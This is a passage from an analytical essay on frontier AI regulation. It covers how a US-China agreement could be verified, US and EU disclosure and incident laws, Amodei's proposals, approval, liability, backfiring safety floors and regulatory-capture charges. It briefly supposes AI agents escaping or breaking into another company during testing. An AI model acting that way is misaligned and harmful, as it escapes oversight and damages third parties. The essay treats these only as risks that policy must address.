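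Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks that the United States has room to slow down, because he estimates that it has nine times as much computing power as China. One objection he considers is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If four American developers split the American total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. Antitrust law and commercial rivalry would make it hard for the American developers to pool theirs.

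Legislators can't work out from these sums how much of a lead is enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the real obstacle is anxiety about China, which people justify by citing whatever Chinese strength is in the news, such as its electricity supply or its engineers. Her explanation may be unfair to some opponents, who could reasonably want a margin for surprises. But an opponent who says that an eight-month lead is too small should be able to say whether 12 or 24 months would be enough. If no lead would be enough, the objection doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

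### What an agreement would have to check

An agreement with China would make the size of the lead less important. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what anyone may build. IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls, which give China reason both to bargain and to distrust the offer.

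The American government can enforce a rule at home by threatening legal action. With a rule between countries, each side would need to check that the other was complying, and IFP describes four methods that might let them do this without exposing trade secrets.

- Meters in data centres would record things like power use, to show what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure parts inside the chips would confirm claims about how their owner uses them.
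- Spot checks would rerun a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system would inspect confidential records, report only whether the other side had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory.

If a developer hides 300 forbidden jobs and inspectors spot-check a random 1% of all jobs by rerunning them, they have about a 95% chance of rerunning at least one forbidden job. But they would also have to recognise it. A model writing code for its successor may look much like one writing code for a customer, and inspectors probably couldn't tell them apart with a power meter. A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify than Amodei's limit on what finished models may do.

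None of this works if a country has an undeclared data centre. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones with satellite images, heat sensors and records of chip sales. It says that none of the four methods is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Until the methods are ready, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of whole data centres, whereas a chemist could check compliance with the phosphorus convention by testing a box of matches.

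## Choosing the rule for AI and checking who gains from it

Some rules are harder to check than others, depending on what they demand. Any official can see whether a developer has published a safety plan, but blocking a dangerous model requires someone who can recognise one. The companies that would have to obey the rules have proposed several of them, and critics suspect these companies of regulatory capture.

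Some binding rules for frontier AI already apply, while others exist only as bills or essays.

| Rule | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the gravest risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
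| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU product liability law | Compensate people whom defective software harms | Covers software from 9 December 2026 |
| Amodei's June framework | Hire independent evaluators and accept a government power to block release | Proposed |
| Amodei's November principles | Accept checks on training as well, and wait 60 to 90 days | Proposed |
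| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Don't build superintelligent AI | Introduced in September 2026 |

### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

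New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as another transparency law.

These duties are easy to check, because an official only has to see whether a document exists and whether a report arrived on time. But California's law doesn't say how safe a model must be. A developer can obey it by following a modest framework, and would break it by falling short of an ambitious one, so its lawyers have a reason to promise less. The blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another "for real".

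The penalties are also small. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million every 13 minutes.

The EU AI Act has heavier ones. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, examine the model and order the company to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

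Even so, the Act's reporting duty fits frontier models badly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The duty falls on the model's developer, but the Act defines a serious incident by the behaviour of an AI system, which is a finished product built on the model, such as a chatbot. The Commission's guidelines therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed contains similar wording, but neither document is binding. If a developer's agents broke into another company during a test, the developer's lawyers could still dispute whether it had to report the break-in.

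### What an auditor can enforce

The framework that Amodei's company published in June 2026 would go beyond disclosure. Developers would have to publish risk reports, secure their models against theft and hire at least one independent evaluator. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and could impose penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with each violation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

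The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. A private system would need to avoid the weakness of the 1838 steamboat act and Boeing's certification, where companies paid the people who checked them. An agency could instead assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry.

Zvi doubts that a law requiring testing would change much unless a bad result had consequences, because the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. He also thinks any company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the requirements and revealed nothing.

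Amodei's five principles of November would partly address this by letting the government act earlier. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is a hostile opinion piece but describes them in detail. A developer would have to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, with safety requirements for each. It could block a model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. This power is broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which covers only serious harm that a model could foreseeably cause soon.

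Evaluators with employee-like access would help the agency find out what a developer was doing. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had missed some of the bank's weaknesses and hadn't made it fix the others quickly enough. Embedded evaluators could fail in the same way if nobody has to act on what they find.

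Members of both parties have proposed giving the government power to block or shut down AI systems. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) cites a Reuters report that senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The three negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In the House, a Democrat and a Republican filed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI product.

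Sacks objects that officials would use such powers to censor. He expects regulators to delay models over "disinformation" and other unwelcome speech, and says the government pressed social media companies to suppress such speech during the pandemic. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers that his proposed tests cover, and would add protection against political favouritism. Officials could still abuse the power, but a court could check their decisions against the list of dangers.

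### Approval without a published standard

In June 2026 the American government restricted two developers' models without any such list. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. According to Mentat (2026), an anonymous summary of an Axios report, the order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit a model up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing.

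Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics.

Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI plan while he was at the White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary scheme was really compulsory approval. By then OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball's main complaint is that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, including the officials who gave it. Until there was a standard, he expected them to refuse every request for a general release. (He says that these aren't OpenAI's views, though the company had an obvious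 interest in the matter.)

Ball makes the same point with an imaginary drug in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. In a country without drug approval, the government offers companies a voluntary safety review. One company releases a valuable new drug without the review, and a few patients end up in hospital. The government then bans the drug indefinitely without making clear whether it wants the company to fix this side effect, fix all side effects or apologise.

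Delay also costs a frontier developer more than it costs most companies. Ball explains that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. He adds that developers need large numbers of ordinary users to learn which safeguards work, so a long restriction can also slow safety work.

Unclear standards also make it hard for companies to object. The Next Web (2026) reports that industry representatives feared export controls or other retaliation if they pressed the White House for clarity. A trade association for AI companies wanted a formal process to replace what its head of policy called "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of confusion for both the country and the developers. Even Sacks, who had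 defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Ball's criticism is a strong argument against approval at an official's discretion, but a much weaker one against approval in general. A deadline like the one in the 1938 drug law would force an examiner to find a reason for refusing. A power to block a model, with a right of appeal, would also put the burden on the government, because the developer could release the model unless the government blocked it. But under either rule, an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through.

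### Liability for the damage

Sacks would rely mainly on liability. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. He objects in particular to an approval process that would replace product liability. His worry is reasonable because approval has sometimes protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that full FDA approval of a medical device bars many state-law claims that the device was unsafe.

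Amodei agrees with him on this point, since Amodei's November proposals would leave existing liability in place. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability because it would cost Anthropic money, but that complaint is now out of date. The remaining dispute is whether liability is enough by itself.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. Someone injured by a defective program will have to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was careless. But only individuals can claim under this law, so a company like Hugging Face would need another basis to sue over a break-in.

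The Townhall article argues that liability is fairer to startups than an audit, because it rises with what a product does. This is true only until the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose that two developers each create a 1% chance per year of $10 billion in damage, and each could remove the danger by spending $20 million a year. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A developer with assets of $50 billion would have to pay for all of it, so the precaution is worth buying. A developer with assets of $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is only

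1% × $500 million = $5 million.

The small developer saves money by leaving the danger in place. Liability therefore puts the weakest pressure on small developers with dangerous models. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would have to charge for the full $100 million. But the insurer would have to guess the risk, and the premium might be more than the small developer could pay.

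### Waiting periods and bans

It is hard to decide when Amodei's compulsory wait before a new model may help to build later ones should start, though its length in days looks easy to check. According to HotAir, the wait would apply only to a "significantly more capable" model, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. Suppose the law counted a 10% improvement on some test as significant. A developer could make four improvements of 5% each and never have to wait, although its last model would be 22% better than its first. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the wait, but the result would still depend on the test.

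Someone also has to check what the developer does with the model in the meantime. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computer records could probably tell whether the model was writing training code, but would find it harder to tell whether the code was for safety research.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), which opposes them, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it the next day. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying the country must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control".

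Under a ban, officials wouldn't have to weigh benefits against risks for every model, which would help if they are easily pressured or misled. But they would still have to know which models the ban covered. If they test a finished model to see whether humans can control it, they may find out too late that humans can't. A limit on computing power would apply before training, but it would also stop some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing.

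Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. Zvi replies that only the first reason depends on what China does. He wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone. If Amodei wouldn't, even a perfect treaty wouldn't settle their disagreement.

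### When a safety floor lowers safety

A legislator also has to decide which companies a rule should bind. One company develops a general model, and another, such as a seller of hospital software, adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; a version appeared in PNAS in 2026) shows how regulating only the second company, whose product reaches patients, can make that product less safe.

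In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in its AI model's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. Finally, the two companies split the product's revenue in a fixed proportion.

This example leaves out performance and uses simple figures. Each point of safety brings in $1 million from customers, which the companies split equally. Adding *s* points costs a company *s*²/20 million dollars, so each further point costs more than the last.

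Without a law, each company gains $500,000 from an extra point of safety, so it adds points until the next one would cost more than that. Each company stops at 5 points, and the product ends up with 10. Each company receives $5 million, spends $1.25 million and makes a profit of $3.75 million.

Now suppose the specialist is not allowed to sell a product with fewer than 8 points. If the developer keeps adding 5 points, it still earns $3.75 million. But if it adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 8, and the developer receives $4 million, half of the revenue, and spends nothing. So the developer stops investing in safety, and the product ends up with 8 points instead of 10.

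| Safety floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $3.75m | $3.75m |
| 8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 8 | 8 | $4.0m | $0.8m |
| 8 for the developer's model | 8 | 5 | 13 | $3.3m | $5.25m |
| 8 for the model, 16 for the product | 8 | 8 | 16 | $4.8m | $4.8m |

In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without a law. Each had been limiting its spending because half of the benefit went to the other. With both floors in place, each company can count on the other to do its share, which is how a law solves the prisoner's dilemma.

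Regulating both companies isn't enough if the floors are weak. With a floor of 1 for the model and 8 for the product, the developer would add only 1 point, and final safety would still be 8. A product floor above 10 can't make the product less safe than it was without a law, though a very high floor could make the specialist give up.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floors backfire in a whole family of such games with costs of this shape, and they simulate more than 105,000 pairs of floors for one of them. The proof requires that the companies would invest something in safety without a law, which means customers must be paying for it. This condition fits software that might give a patient the wrong dose, but it fits a model that helps a criminal attack strangers much less well. If nobody pays for protection against such an attack, the companies spend nothing on it without a law, so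 a floor can't make them spend less.

The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number, and that the specialist builds on the developer's safety work without damaging it. The paper acknowledges that adapting an AI system can in fact weaken its safeguards. The model also leaves out competition from rival developers offering the specialist a safer system, which would discourage the developer from cutting back on safety. The two companies might also avoid the problem through a contract in which the specialist paid more for a safer system.

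The result still counts against regulating only the uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that rules on use can burden developers anyway, by making customers reluctant to adopt AI. They don't favour regulating particular models either, because a definition based on computing power quickly goes out of date, and a product's dangers increasingly depend on the software around the model. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers.

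### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked in federal regulation, gave the best-known account of who gains from such rules. His example was the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors were closed. Yandle argued that lasting regulation often has both kinds of supporter, because the moral supporters give politicians a respectable public reason for it and those who profit have a financial motive to keep up the pressure.

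The meat inspection law of 1906 fits this pattern. Upton Sinclair's novel outraged the public, but Malone News points out that the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell in Europe. Their main dispute with the bill's sponsor was over who should pay for the inspectors, and they got the Treasury to pay. The article describes this as a way to burden smaller competitors. Other compliance costs may have burdened them, but public payment for inspectors would have helped small packers too.

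In a 1987 paper on workplace safety and pollution rules, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for the effect of such burdens. They distinguished two ways a rule can favour some firms over others. The same requirement may cost one firm more per unit than another, or the government may enforce it more strictly against some firms. Their estimates suggested that large, unionised firms in the older industrial states could gain more from their rivals' higher costs than they lost by complying, at the expense of smaller and non-union firms elsewhere. Marvel saw the same pattern in the factory acts, where rules on children's hours cost water mills more than steam mills.

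Such gains are hard to estimate because large and small firms differ in many other ways. The study of random inspections in California found no detectable loss of sales or jobs at the inspected firms, so a safety rule doesn't have to do much damage to the firms it covers. But the study wouldn't include firms that never opened because of the rules.

### A fixed cost for a large and a small developer

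Suppose every developer, whatever its size, had to spend $20 million a year on lawyers, security staff and outside evaluators to comply with an AI law.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $40 billion | 0.05% |
| Medium | $500 million | 4% |
| Small | $100 million | 20% |

The burden is 400 times as heavy for the small developer as for the large one, and could easily exceed the small developer's profit. The law could therefore protect the large developer from a future rival even if every official enforced it honestly.

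Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million removes the small developer's burden but discourages companies near the threshold from growing. A company that grows from $490 million to $505 million gains $15 million in revenue but has to pay $20 million to comply. Phasing in the duties would make the jump in costs less abrupt. The government could also do the testing itself and charge each developer 0.05% of its revenue. The large developer would still pay $20 million, but the small one would pay $50,000. The small developer would still have to pay for its own security, however, because a dangerous model needs protection from equally skilled thieves whatever the size of its owner.

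### The charge of capture

Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for rules may simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming startups. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the leading developers' joint safety plans a cartel.

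Anthropic's main reply is that its proposals exempt small companies. Co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

Sacks disputes this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that a bill drafted by Anthropic treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. HotAir says that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and that California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. Under the projection used to criticise California's vetoed bill, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about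 $3 million in 2029, which many startups could afford.

The June framework, however, covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a bill that uses only the computing threshold, but weak against one that also includes this financial test. A startup that is exempt today could still grow past these limits, and Sacks says the draft would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley. The June framework would have officials review the criteria at least once a year and later replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do.

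A size threshold has a drawback that supporters of AI rules seldom mention. If one careless company can endanger the public, that company might be small. The more fully a law exempts small developers to avoid capture, the more it depends on dangerous models staying expensive to build. A test based on capability would cover small developers of dangerous models, but they would then have to pay for the safeguards. If the danger is real, only government funding could spare them that expense without leaving the public exposed.

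Anthropic can also answer that its proposals would bind Anthropic itself, at some cost. If Ball is right that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months, any delay to a release is expensive for the leading companies. But Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the November essay, and a critic could say that investors expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. Investors may also have thought that the rules would never pass, or have been reacting to something else, so a single day's rise is weak evidence either way.

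Sacks also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anybody's permission. If so, they have a fair chance of keeping an agreement because they can watch each other, although antitrust law limits what they may agree. But the Townhall article that quotes him calls AI "among the most competitive sectors in America today". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and they support different objections to regulation. If there is a duopoly, a law is less necessary to stop a race, but the two companies have more power to shape any law in their favour. Companies in a crowded market would find it harder to slow down together.

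Critics have also attacked the evaluators' independence. Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". An evaluator's ties to a company matter even if its work is honest, because outsiders cannot easily check that it is. A law could make evaluators disclose their funding and forbid them to examine a company whose investors support them. That ban would exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models, so the government might have to train its own evaluators.

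Sincere leaders can still propose a rule with a clause that harms competitors for no good reason, and a rule can save lives even if the company proposed it cynically. Some people defend Anthropic by saying that its leaders mean what they say, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes from long experience of corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may be right, but a company's self-interest is still a good reason to read its proposal closely, though it doesn't justify rejecting the proposal unread.

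It helps to check which parts of a proposal a company has worked out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's June framework. It found that OpenAI had specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the organisations that would assess developers. OpenAI would benefit from preemption as soon as Congress passed such a law, but the public would have to wait for somebody to design the tests. Congress could remove that advantage by leaving state laws in force until the tests exist and developers have begun to take them.
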